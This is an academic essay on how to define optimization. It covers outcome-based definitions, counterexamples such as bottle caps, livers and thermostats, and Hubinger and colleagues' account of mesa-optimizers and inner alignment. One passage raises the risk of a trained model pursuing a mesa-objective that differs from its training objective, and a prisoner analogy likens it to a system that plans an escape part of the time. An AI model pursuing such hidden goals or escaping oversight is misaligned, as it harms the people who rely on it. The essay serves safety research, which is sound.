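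The dynamics can thus rule out many contrived targets, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily interesting. Simple systems with attractors are very common. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors represent optimizers, and says that the more interesting ones are agents.

### Goals without an end state

Some goals have no target set. One reader gave the example of wanting to travel as fast as possible, where a higher speed is always better, so no state counts as reaching the target. The reader proposed replacing the target set with a utility function and keeping the perturbations. Another option is to use a series of targets, such as "faster than 100 kilometres per hour" and "faster than 200", and to ask which of them the system reaches within a given time. Both changes abandon the single division between target states and all others, which makes the definition more like the earlier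 measures, which use orderings and utilities.

The definition has the opposite problem with goals of pure maintenance. A commenter described a highly capable AI that keeps a chess set in one position for as long as it can, but doesn't try to restore the position once somebody disturbs the pieces. Its basin is no larger than its target set, so the definition excludes it no matter how well it guards the board. A program that solves an equation directly by algebra also fits the definition badly, since it has no running estimate to disturb.

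### Entropy

The temperature of a metal bar evens out from almost any starting distribution, and evens out again if somebody heats one end. One reader asked whether this makes the bar an optimizing system, and whether any closed system would then optimize for entropy (roughly, the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside). Flint had considered the universe as a whole and answered that states of maximum entropy make up nearly all possible states. The target is therefore hardly smaller than the basin, and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

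That answer works if one counts arrangements of atoms. If one counts temperature distributions instead, only one is uniform and a great many are uneven, so the bar qualifies. The billiard table is similar, since the balls come to rest only by passing their energy as heat to the atoms of the table and the air.

A more serious objection to counting atoms, raised by a second reader, is that no closed physical system can funnel a large set of states into a small one, because entropy does not fall. The laws of motion are reversible at the smallest scale, so different states always have different successors. According to *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, optimization can therefore lower the entropy only of a subsystem, while the total must not decrease. One comment on *consider using reversible automata for alignment research* describes the extreme case of a world with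 finitely many states and a reversible rule. Such a world visits every accessible state equally often, so no optimization can last.

The grid shows how the two facts are compatible. If B prints each of its moves on a tape, the marker still reaches the same cell from all 25 starting cells, but the marker and tape together end in 25 different states, because one can trace the moves backwards to find the start. Without a tape, the information about the starting cell leaves the controller as heat.

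Flint proposes to assume an outside source of power, or to require only that the system tends towards its target up to some time $T$. *Defining optimization* likewise suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a system's path. But neither change makes the atoms of a closed chamber converge. Flint's first statement of the definition avoids the problem, because it requires only some *part* of the universe, such as the marker, the house or the stored estimate, to move towards the target. The builders can then put up their house while the chamber's total entropy keeps rising, provided the observer has said in advance which part of the chamber to watch.

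## Bottle caps, bowls and thermostats as counterexamples

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published two examples of things that don't optimize in any ordinary sense but that outcome-based definitions seem to count as optimizers. He worried that programmers might unknowingly train a controller that is itself an optimizer. A good definition would let them check the code for this before running it.

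### The bottle cap

A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle. If it were missing, loose or pierced, the water would eventually evaporate or spill. Under the counterfactual variant, which compares what happens with what would have happened without the system, the cap therefore optimizes for water staying in the bottle. Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, objects that the cap is only a rigid object. Its designer wanted the water to stay inside, but that doesn't make the cap an optimizer.

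Yudkowsky's measure rates the cap even more highly. Suppose that, in the baseline, each water molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in a room with a thousand times the bottle's volume. Each molecule inside the bottle then adds about 10 bits, so half a litre of water scores more than $10^{26}$ bits, while the controllers on the grid score 4.64. But Yudkowsky also requires that naming a goal shorten the description of the system, which excludes the cap because "a rigid object of this shape" is already a short description. Filan accepts this requirement but is uneasy with it, because a system that misses its goal in complicated ways should surely still count as an optimizer, even if anyone who reads its source code can predict it.

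Flint excludes the cap for a different reason. The basin of attraction and the target set both consist of the states in which the water is in the bottle, so the system doesn't move from a larger set to a smaller one. If somebody puts one water molecule outside the bottle, the cap doesn't bring it back.

One reader tested this reply with a bottle cap that has water in it. The water evaporates, so the cap tends to dry out from almost any starting amount, and adding a few drops only delays this. Flint agreed that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in one central place would be an optimizing system, much like a ball rolling downhill, though it doesn't resemble an agent. Under Flint's definition, even the closed bottle qualifies if the target is water pooled at the bottom, because the drops on the walls run back down after every shake, but it doesn't qualify if the target is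 water "somewhere inside the bottle".

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has manufacturing arms to help. It seems to be a real optimizer, but whether Flint's definition includes it depends on what it does after somebody pulls it off. The definition includes the cap if it screws itself back on, and excludes it if it only fends off hands and pliers and would lie idle once removed. The definition likewise excludes the ordinary cap and the AI that guards a chess set.

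Armstrong suggests that a genuine optimizer succeeds in a much larger set of environments, including hostile ones, while an ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of them. This criterion ranks the two caps correctly. But another commenter asked how to count and weight the environments, since a boulder outperforms a person at some tasks under realistic conditions, such as staying in place during a storm.

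### The liver and the bank balance

Filan's other example, a liver, is harder to dismiss with a short description because it is complicated. Without a working liver, its owner would die and earn nothing, so the liver greatly affects the owner's bank balance. Given how the rest of the body works, it is also hard to imagine what else a liver could do to raise the balance much further. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes income, and Filan finds it more accurate to say that it detoxifies substances, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

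Flint treats the person and the surrounding economy together as the system. It tends towards a high bank balance and gets past a fair range of obstacles, so it is an optimizing system. As with the tree, Flint thinks the question of which part does the optimizing has no answer. The liver is necessary, like the fuel pump in a car, and Flint thinks there is nothing more to find out about whether it optimizes.

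This avoids the absurd verdict but has a serious drawback, since people who worry about a trained model usually want to know about one part of a larger system. We also seem able to say more about the liver, which releases sugar when its owner's blood sugar falls but carries on as before when their bank balance falls. A commenter made the related point that the liver affects income only through health, so it is better described as optimizing health. Filan agrees that a liver optimizes something and denies only that it optimizes income. We can therefore ask which disturbances a part compensates for, even when we can't divide the whole system neatly into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes.

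### The ball in a bowl

A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point in the bowl, and rolls back after a push. Flint uses a valley instead of a bowl and counts the ball as an optimizing system. The ball also gets credit under Yudkowsky's score, as the marker on the tray with a dip did. It gets credit under the counterfactual variant too, because without the bowl it would probably end up somewhere else.

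Flint makes this verdict easier to accept by treating the ball as a weak case. The system recovers if somebody moves the ball, but not if they replace it with a cube or put a barrier in its way. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint imagines a continuous series of systems between these two, each able to overcome more kinds of obstacle than the last. The drawback is that a tiny change to the robot can disable or redirect it, as with the robot that moves a vase.

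### An older version of the problem

Philosophers of science discussed the same bowl decades earlier. From the 1940s onwards, they tried to explain what a hunting falcon, a kidney and a heat-seeking missile have in common without referring to anyone's intentions. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces this project through Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow to Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel. The resulting theory rests on two properties. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within limits. Plasticity corresponds closely to Flint's basin of attraction, and persistence to the words "despite perturbations".

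Nagel's standard example was the water content of blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, and so is a pendulum that comes to rest. Bedau calls this the *equilibrium problem* in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel thought a concept that fits nearly every process would be superfluous, so he added a condition, adapted from Sommerhoff, that the variables governing the system must be independent. The marble fails this condition because its position in the bowl fixes the force that pushes it back. The blood system meets it because no law of nature alone ties a given water level to a given rate of kidney activity, and the link exists only because of how the body is built.

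It is not obvious which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tests six versions of the condition:

| Proposed condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
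| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds to the blood and not to the other |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Most genuine cases fail, because a working system keeps the two in balance |
| They are independent except for the balance that the system itself creates | The marble passes, because the balance disappears if the bowl breaks |
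| The causal link from disturbance to correction is not simple and direct | A pendulum passes if one adds enough machinery, such as a heater controlled by the traffic on a bridge |

Nagel proposed the fifth version in response to criticism from Andrew Woodfield. Nagel illustrated it with the governor of a steam engine, which regulates the engine's speed only while it is connected. Bedau answers that the marble needs its bowl in the same way.

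Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value for anyone. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the marble would move in the same way but would be part of a goal-directed system. This value requirement works well for organs and tools, but badly for predicting harm. A machine with no interests of its own might persistently bring about something that benefits nobody, and its behaviour would not count as goal-directed.

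One could instead accept that marbles and pendulums have goals. Bedau objects that a faulty system would then have the wrong goal, since it persistently tends towards the wrong state. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the definition. The square-root program with too large a step keeps returning to two wrong numbers, and someone predicting its output needs to know those numbers more than what its programmer intended.

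The philosophers also worried about the opposite mistake of leaving out systems that have a goal but don't reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots by more each time and misses. Israel Scheffler's example, which Tugby discusses, is a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat is hunting a mouse, but nothing in the outcome shows it. Saying that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared doesn't identify its goal either, because it would also have gone after a bowl of cream.

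Woodfield considered adding a condition that there are no obstacles. But nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the condition only means that the outcome occurs unless something prevents it. Flint's definition avoids part of this difficulty, because a system that fails from one state can still qualify by succeeding from many others, but that doesn't help with a system that always fails.

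Okasha (2022) judges in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that attempts to define goal-directedness by behaviour have failed, because a system's behaviour leaves open which goal it has, if any. Okasha considers it more promising to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. If the supposed examples of goal-directedness share no such state, people may group them together only because they all look like somebody deliberately pursuing an aim.

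### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. The room stays near 20 °C when it would otherwise cool to the outdoor temperature, and it warms up again after someone opens a window. All the outcome-based definitions therefore count the thermostat and its room as an optimizing system. This is easier to accept than counting the marble as one, because a thermostat measures the temperature and stores a target that anyone can change by turning the dial.

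But a thermostat doesn't search. It compares one reading with one stored number and switches the boiler on or off accordingly. It never works out how warm the room would be with the boiler on and with it off in order to choose the better option. It arguably meets Okasha's condition of an inner state that represents the goal, although Tugby doubts that such simple systems literally represent anything. A system can therefore store a goal without searching for ways to reach it.

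The stored number may also differ from the outcome. One of Flint's readers pointed out that tampering with the sensor can change the target, just as turning the dial can. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C and its sensor reads 3 degrees too low, it keeps the room at 23 °C. An observer who watches only the room will conclude that the target is 23 °C, while one who opens the thermostat will find a setting of 20 °C.

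*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contains the best-known philosophical treatment of thermostats. Dennett describes the *intentional stance*, a strategy for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On this view, anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really has beliefs and desires. A thermostat just about qualifies, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold.

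Dennett considers the objection that a lectern would qualify too. If we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can predict that it will stay where it is, and it does. Dennett replies that this gives us no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. The same reply answers the counterexample of the ordinary bottle cap.

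This resembles Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal must make for a shorter or more useful description, which had the drawback that the same controller could count as an optimizer for one observer and not for another. Dennett resists that conclusion because he thinks a real pattern exists whether or not a particular observer needs it. In his example, Martians can predict every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone, but they miss a real pattern if they don't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares. An observer who has memorised controller B's table can likewise predict each move without mentioning a goal, but may not notice that 65,535 other tables would also bring the marker to the centre by a shortest route.

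Dennett also argues that we can infer a good deal about a system's internals from rich enough behaviour. The mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. Suppose engineers give it an eye that recognises shivering people, let it infer from a map that Winnipeg in December is cold, and have it choose and buy the fuel. These additions require a much more complicated inner structure, which could do fewer and fewer other jobs. Eventually it becomes natural to say that the device represents its surroundings. But this argument is about representation, which Dennett allows to be implicit in how the device is organised. It doesn't establish that the device compares candidate actions.

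*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test, the "unity condition". An animal gets food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Describing them all as seeking food shows something they have in common that the chemistry would not reveal. But a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying it wants something adds nothing. The test separates thermostats from animals, but it would also exclude a search program if one algorithm accounts for all its choices.

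### A player who makes winning less likely

Under the counterfactual variant, the cap and the liver count as optimizing things they don't optimize. Filan later described an optimizer that doesn't satisfy the variant, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The example is modeled on a thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided otherwise. She seems responsible even though she could not have avoided shooting him.

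In Filan's version, a fairly good player of the board game Go considers possible moves and chooses those that make a win more likely. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and will take over if they vanish or start to play badly. If the player has a 70 per cent chance of winning and Shin would have a 99 per cent chance, removing the player raises the chance of a win by 29 percentage points. Under the counterfactual variant, the player is therefore optimizing for a loss, which is plainly wrong, as they are literally searching for moves that help them win.

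Under Yudkowsky's score, a win against a competent opponent is worth many bits if the baseline is random play, but only 0.014 bits if the baseline is Shin taking over. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer, perhaps only when the opponent is weaker than the player. But that definition applies to everything in the room, including Shin. The result would be the same if the player had fallen asleep and Shin had played the whole game, so the definition doesn't isolate what the player contributes.

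A commenter replied that the player may have a different goal, such as winning without help or having fun. This reply could excuse any behaviour unless we prefer simple goals, but the commenter recognised that this approach handles mistakes badly. For example, a woman who loves paintings might have always lived in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, so she keeps pressing it, but it actually destroys them. If we inferred her goal from the results, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

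Getting this case right requires considering all the worlds that would have given her the same evidence. In most of them, the button presumably does create paintings. This requires a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to those worlds before any evidence comes in. If everybody is judged by one standard prior, anyone who starts from different assumptions will look foolish. The alternative is to find out the woman's own prior, but that means learning something about her mind, which an outcome-based definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

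Tugby shows that similar cases have long been a problem for attempts to define *dispositions*, such as fragility, by what would happen in certain circumstances. A wire can be live even if a safety device would cut the power the instant anyone touched it. Philosophers have added provisos to handle such cases, but critics have then found new counterexamples. Tugby sees enough evidence to explore the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that explains what a system would do, rather than consisting in it, but doesn't claim that a successful definition is impossible.

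### Degrees, extra conditions or internals

Accepting that optimization comes in degrees is a good response to the bowl and the thermostat. Nagel doubted that the line between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis. In a passage that Suppes (2012) quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalls that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, because each was supposedly moving to its natural place. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, also treat agency as graded, but measure it by how many levels of structure an agent has inside it. Flint's scale depends on how much interference a system can overcome. Neither kind of scale settles what the liver or the Go player is optimizing for, because that requires deciding which part of the system to credit with optimizing, and for which goal.

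Extra conditions can help with that. One commenter on Filan's examples proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways to affect it, and connect the two so that some objective tends to rise. The cap fails because it senses nothing, and the liver fails as an optimizer of income because it senses blood, not bank balances. The thermostat passes, as do both controllers on the grid. A bubble rising through water is unclear because it passes only if we say it could have gone another way. Rosenblueth and colleagues instead counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was *active*, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. This excludes the marble, but also a soaring bird, which they listed as passive because the energy for its flight comes from outside it.

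Filan concluded that a better definition should refer to the algorithm a system runs. Gradient ascent, for example, is an optimization algorithm because anyone who examines it can see that each step improves the objective a little. Filan had no general definition of this kind, and wrote in a later review that, as far as Filan knew, nobody had developed one.

Nagel had rejected a similar proposal, by the biologist Ernst Mayr, that an inner program makes a process goal-directed. Nagel's main objection was that nobody can observe the program, so our judgements about goals must be based on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we find out whether it is. Behaviour may be our best evidence for an inner mechanism even if the mechanism is what makes something goal-directed. Those who define optimization by an inner mechanism still have to decide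 which mechanism is required. A thermostat is an optimizer if a stored goal that guides behaviour is enough, but not if an optimizer must also compare candidates.

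## Optimization as internal search

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This definition requires both a stored goal and a comparison of candidates, so a thermostat is not an optimizer.

The word *internally* excludes things that are merely the product of a search. A person compared possible shapes to design the bottle cap, and a training algorithm adjusted the weights of an image classifier, but the cap doesn't search and the classifier usually doesn't either. Whether a system counts as an optimizer also depends on where one draws its boundary. Some of the best chess and Go programs combine a trained network, which supplies heuristics, with a tree search that programmers wrote by hand. The whole program searches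 internally, but the network may not.

The word *searching* excludes lookup tables. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that learns the correct output for each input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer, so controller B doesn't qualify. They don't say how many candidates a search must consider, or how it must get from one to the next.

The *search space* can consist of outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar, and the candidates needn't be in a form people would recognise. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a network that plans by searching a tree of future states represented in its own internal encoding. TreeQN's designers built in the tree search, but Hubinger and colleagues think training could in principle produce a similar planner without a built-in search, because other researchers had shown that networks with memory can learn optimization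 algorithms.

*Scoring high* is weaker than scoring highest, so a program that stops at the first good enough route still qualifies.

The requirement of an *explicitly represented* objective is the hardest to apply. Controller A stores the position of the goal, which is a fully explicit objective. But A also selects short routes because it lists the nearest cells first, even though its program doesn't specify that shorter is better. The stored objective therefore describes only part of what A's search selects for.

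Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. They expect it to be difficult to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, both for this reason and because neural networks are hard to interpret.

### Objectives outside and inside the model

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the search that produces a network from any search the network itself runs. The *base optimizer* is the training algorithm, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to select weights. If the trained network also searches, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses in that search is the *mesa-objective*. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer sits one level above an optimizer and tunes it, while a mesa-optimizer sits one level below. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, not to a small agent inside it.

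*Outer alignment* means getting the base objective to match what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the terms with evolution, which they treat as a base optimizer that selects organisms for genetic fitness. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, but human brains run their own searches, with objectives that differ from evolution's. For example, a person may decide not to have children. Evolution doesn't strictly meet the definition, since nothing in nature stores fitness as an objective function. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison only as an analogy and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

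The *behavioural objective* is the one that a system's behaviour appears to maximize. They propose to identify it as whatever perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that infers an objective from observed behaviour, would recover. Arguably every system has such an objective, even a brick, because one can always write

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

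where $\pi(s)$ is what the system in fact does in situation $s$. A bottle cap perfectly maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Like the lectern's supposed beliefs in Dennett's example, this objective has no predictive power. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to have a more informative behavioural objective, since it systematically selects its outputs for their score.

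But a non-optimizer can have an informative objective too. Controllers A and B have the same policy, so any method that works from behaviour alone must assign them the same objective. "Bring the marker to the centre in as few moves as possible" describes both, and it takes far less space than B's table. One reader also objected that "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning has no clear meaning, because somebody has to decide whether to allow for the system's mistakes and biases, and how to choose between objectives that fit the behaviour equally well.

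Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that their real worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure for coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The grid illustrates both doubts. B moves the marker coherently towards the centre without searching. If A drew a new goal at random before every step, it would still search for a route to an explicit goal each time, but the marker would wander. Their definition therefore identifies a class of mechanisms that they think worth studying, but does not settle how closely that class matches the systems they worry about.

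### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, responded to the paper by arguing that people use "optimizer" for two quite different kinds of process. A *selection process* tries many candidates, gets feedback on each, and outputs one of them. Trying a bad candidate takes time but doesn't affect the others. A *control process* gets only one path, and each decision affects which options remain. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it can't fly the same approach again to test a different adjustment.

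This difference partly explains why optimization is hard to measure. A selector has an explicit set of candidates and an explicit objective, so an observer can compare its output with a randomly chosen candidate. For a controller, the observer has to supply the alternatives, the baseline and possibly the objective.

A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to keep track of its target. Demski, who isn't sure how real missiles work, supposes that it then computes its course from fixed formulas. Such a missile has a model and an objective represented in that model, but it isn't an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, because it doesn't compare candidate courses.

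A chess program is a controller, because it plays each game once and every move counts. It chooses each move by examining many possible continuations, so it also contains a selector. Demski regards this as the best known way to build a very powerful controller. Controller A has the same structure on a small scale.

A selector can also contain a controller. A good search algorithm has to choose which candidate to examine next, and it can't recover the computing time spent on a poor choice. Some algorithms choose using a model of how scores vary across the search space, and may even run a further search on that model.

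Demski tries several ways to sharpen the distinction and finds problems with each. Perfect feedback can't define selection, because the usual training algorithms for neural networks select despite noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. A better criterion is that only the final result matters in selection, whereas every step matters in control. But natural selection is a counterexample, since it has to work with living organisms in every generation. Demski is unsure, but suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. We can treat a chess program as a controller when we ask how it will do against an opponent, and as a selector when we ask how it picks a move from the game tree.

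Demski also doubts that a system must search to resemble an agent. Plants achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent stored target, but the 2019 definition excludes them along with bottle caps.

### Search in the map and in the territory

A search inside a controller ranks options in a model, but the controller's success depends on what happens in the world. John Wentworth later distinguished searches mainly by where their options are. A satnav runs a *search in the map* because it compares routes in a model of the roads. A *search in the territory* works directly on the world. The same algorithm can often be used for either kind of search.

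Suppose a controller C has no map of the grid, but can recognise the centre when the marker gets there. From the top left corner, it pushes the marker to each cell in the order A would check them, travelling between them through cells it already knows. It reaches the centre after 32 moves, while A checks the same thirteen cells in its map and then gets the marker there in four moves.

A can also reuse its map for any of the 25 possible goals, whereas C has to explore again for each one. But map errors can't affect C, and C will find a way around a wall that A's map doesn't show. C tries candidates one after another and tests each against an explicit goal. It still fails Hubinger and colleagues' definition if we read "internally" literally, because the candidates are cells on the tray.

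Wentworth's category of search in the territory also includes thermostats and water flowing downhill. One reader objected that this leaves the word "search" unexplained, since water doesn't obviously try anything.

### A solver that answers in one step

Consider a program that receives a function $f(x) = ax^2 + bx + c$, with $a$ positive, and has to find its lowest point. It differentiates the formula, sets the slope $2ax + b$ to zero, and solves for $x$:

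$$x = -\frac{b}{2a}$$

A program that minimizes quadratics prints 3 for $x^2 - 6x + 10$. It has an explicit objective and returns the best of infinitely many numbers, but it produces no number except the answer. Read literally, the internal-search definition of optimization excludes this program because it doesn't search.

Gradient descent solves the same problem step by step. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, it produces the estimates 0.6, 1.08 and 1.46, and continues towards 3. People usually count this as search. Yet gradient descent computes only the slope of $f$ at each estimate, not its value, so in a strict sense it doesn't score its candidates. If using the slope is enough to count as search, we need some other reason to exclude the one-step solver, which uses the slope too.

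One proposal is to call a procedure a general search if it accepts any problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. The solver qualifies if quadratic functions are a broad enough class, and B fails because nobody can give it a new goal. But a table with 600 entries, one for each combination of goal and starting cell, would handle every goal on the grid. If the table counts as a search, we are defining search by inputs and outputs rather than by mechanism, which the search-based definition was supposed to avoid. Others therefore reserve the word "search" for procedures that generate and evaluate candidates.

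The solver also fits Flint's definition badly because it doesn't keep a running estimate. One commenter suggested treating the whole computer as the system, with a path from the program's initial state to the printed result. Another replied that the target set must lie within the set of starting states, and that a computer about to run the program may have no states in common with one that has finished.

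Even if we add the finished states to the basin of attraction, nothing corrects the output if somebody changes the printed 3 to a 2 after the program has stopped. If we run the same program in a loop, it recovers by writing 3 again on the next round, although it finds the answer in the same way as the single run. A loop that only prints 3, with no function to minimize, also recovers.

Yudkowsky's score has no such difficulty, because it needs only the result.

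### Hidden candidates and hidden targets

A search doesn't have to list every candidate. Suppose each cell of a 20-by-20 grid charges a toll, and a program must find the cheapest route from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. There are about 35 billion routes. The program can work through the grid cell by cell, storing only the lowest total toll for reaching each one. It finds the cheapest route with just 361 comparisons, because each comparison rules out every route that begins with the more expensive way of reaching a cell.

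The definition doesn't specify how complete a candidate has to be. The program compares partial routes by an explicit score, so it seems natural to call this a search, even though an investigator who looked inside it for a list of complete routes would find none.

An objective can be just as hard to find. Critics of Hubinger and colleagues asked whether an objective spread over a network's connections counts as explicit. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett (2019) took "explicit" to mean that one could easily extract the information. On this reading, the same network could become an optimizer when researchers invent better tools for examining it, which is odd for a property supposed to depend only on internal structure.

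A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, is a borderline case for both requirements. The network estimates how much reward will follow each action available to an agent, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. One author of the 2019 paper was unsure whether to call such an agent an optimizer. It chooses the highest-scoring of several options, and if training went well, the scores represent its objective. The author contrasted it with agents whose training adjusts the policy directly, which need not represent an objective.

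We can build a small version on the grid. For each of the 24 starting cells, controller D stores four numbers, one per direction. Each number is how many moves would remain after a step in that direction. D picks the direction with the smallest number and breaks ties in A's order. It considers four candidates and chooses by score, so by a generous reading it searches. If we delete the numbers and keep only the winning direction for each cell, we get B. The numbers already contain the results of all the planning, so D's final comparison is a very weak reason to say that D optimizes and B doesn't.

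*Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the less clear-cut example of a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics shaped by years of play and many slower searches. The essay doesn't count this as optimization, but suggests that mesa-optimization in current networks may look similar, with heuristics that approximate parts of a search. If so, a researcher who looks only for a clean tree search will miss it.

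### Disputes over the definition

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, agrees that a definition should refer to how a system thinks. Behavioural accounts, in Ngo's view, handle systems badly if they pursue a goal without taking the best actions for it. But Ngo finds "explicit representation" a tricky concept, and asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also puts gradient descent in the same class as a person who makes plans. Ngo would instead ask to what degree a system has each of six traits:

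- awareness of itself as part of the world
- planning
- choosing plans by their outcomes
- concern for large-scale effects
- internal unity
- flexibility

A satnav scores a little on choosing by outcomes, since it reroutes drivers around traffic, and at most slightly on the rest.

Barnett argues that the definition excludes humans, although they are its authors' main example of mesa-optimizers. Barnett estimates that a brain usually considers no more than three or four options before acting and relies mostly on heuristics. One reader replied with an example of three prisoners. The first thinks about escape all day, the second never does, and the third leads an ordinary prison life but spends an hour a day planning an escape. Psychologically, the third prisoner resembles the second, but a guard should worry about the third almost as much as about the first. The reply makes a persuasive case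 that a system can be dangerous even if it searches only some of the time, but it doesn't help to decide whether the planning involves an explicit objective. Hubinger has said that humans probably count, but not as central examples.

The AI safety researcher Tom Everitt questioned whether we need a mesa-objective in addition to a behavioural one. A tree behaves as if it maximizes the sunlight on its leaves, and this description is useful for predicting its behaviour whether or not the tree searches. The mesa-objective is also not always the better guide off distribution. If an agent plans with a learned model that makes sense only in familiar situations, knowing its objective may not help predict its behaviour elsewhere.

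One of the paper's authors accepted the last point but thought it favoured the internal view. If we know that a system makes decisions by evaluating some outcome, we can look for failures where that evaluation is badly connected to the rest of the system. A purely behavioural description doesn't explain why it has worked so far, so it doesn't help us predict when it will stop working. The internal view has this advantage only for people who can examine the system's internals.

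Hubinger defended the mechanistic definition again in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that behaviour might be easier to predict than internals, because training selects mainly on behaviour and researchers understand little about how networks work inside. Hubinger agreed with both points but replied that many different networks may behave identically in training. Which one training produces then depends on its *inductive biases*, its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. These biases act on internals, for instance by favouring simple algorithms, so anyone who wants to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer has to know what an optimizer looks like inside.

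Hubinger's example in the interview resembles the mazes with red doors, except that a green arrow marks the end of each training maze. It gives a good reason to care about a model's internals, but not about search in particular, because a model that approached green arrows by a simple rule could also go to the wrong place once the arrow was somewhere else. The case for defining optimization by search rests on Hubinger's further claim that search is a fairly simple procedure that generalizes well, and that we should therefore expect training to find it.

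## Reaching goals without searching

Controller B brings the marker to the centre from every cell without searching, but its table has only 24 entries. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a much larger table that could be used to hold a conversation. He wanted to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything said to it.

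The machine has to get through an hour of typed conversation with a human judge. Only finitely many strings of sentences fit into an hour of typing, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every string in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation.

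Outcome-based definitions count the machine as an optimizer of sensible conversation, because the exchange stays sensible whatever the judge types and very few of the strings a machine could type would keep it so. The search-based definition excludes it, because the machine searches its list only for entries that match the conversation so far. It has no measure of how sensible a reply is, since the programmers applied that measure when they chose which strings to include. Block also describes a version that stores a tree with one reply to each possible remark, so the machine only has to follow the branch that matches the judge's words.

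Nobody could build either version in full. Block considers an estimate that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, so there would be $10^{1500}$ possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because only the judge's 50 remarks create new branches, but it still has $10^{750}$ branches. Block replies that a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This is correct for claims about what "intelligent" or "optimizer" means, but it is no reason to think that any real system works this way.

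A defender of the behavioural view could therefore also require the system to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this concedes the main point, because the requirement is about how the system works inside. An outcome-based definition of optimization that excludes large tables by limiting memory also depends on the system's internal workings.

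### Direct and amortised optimization

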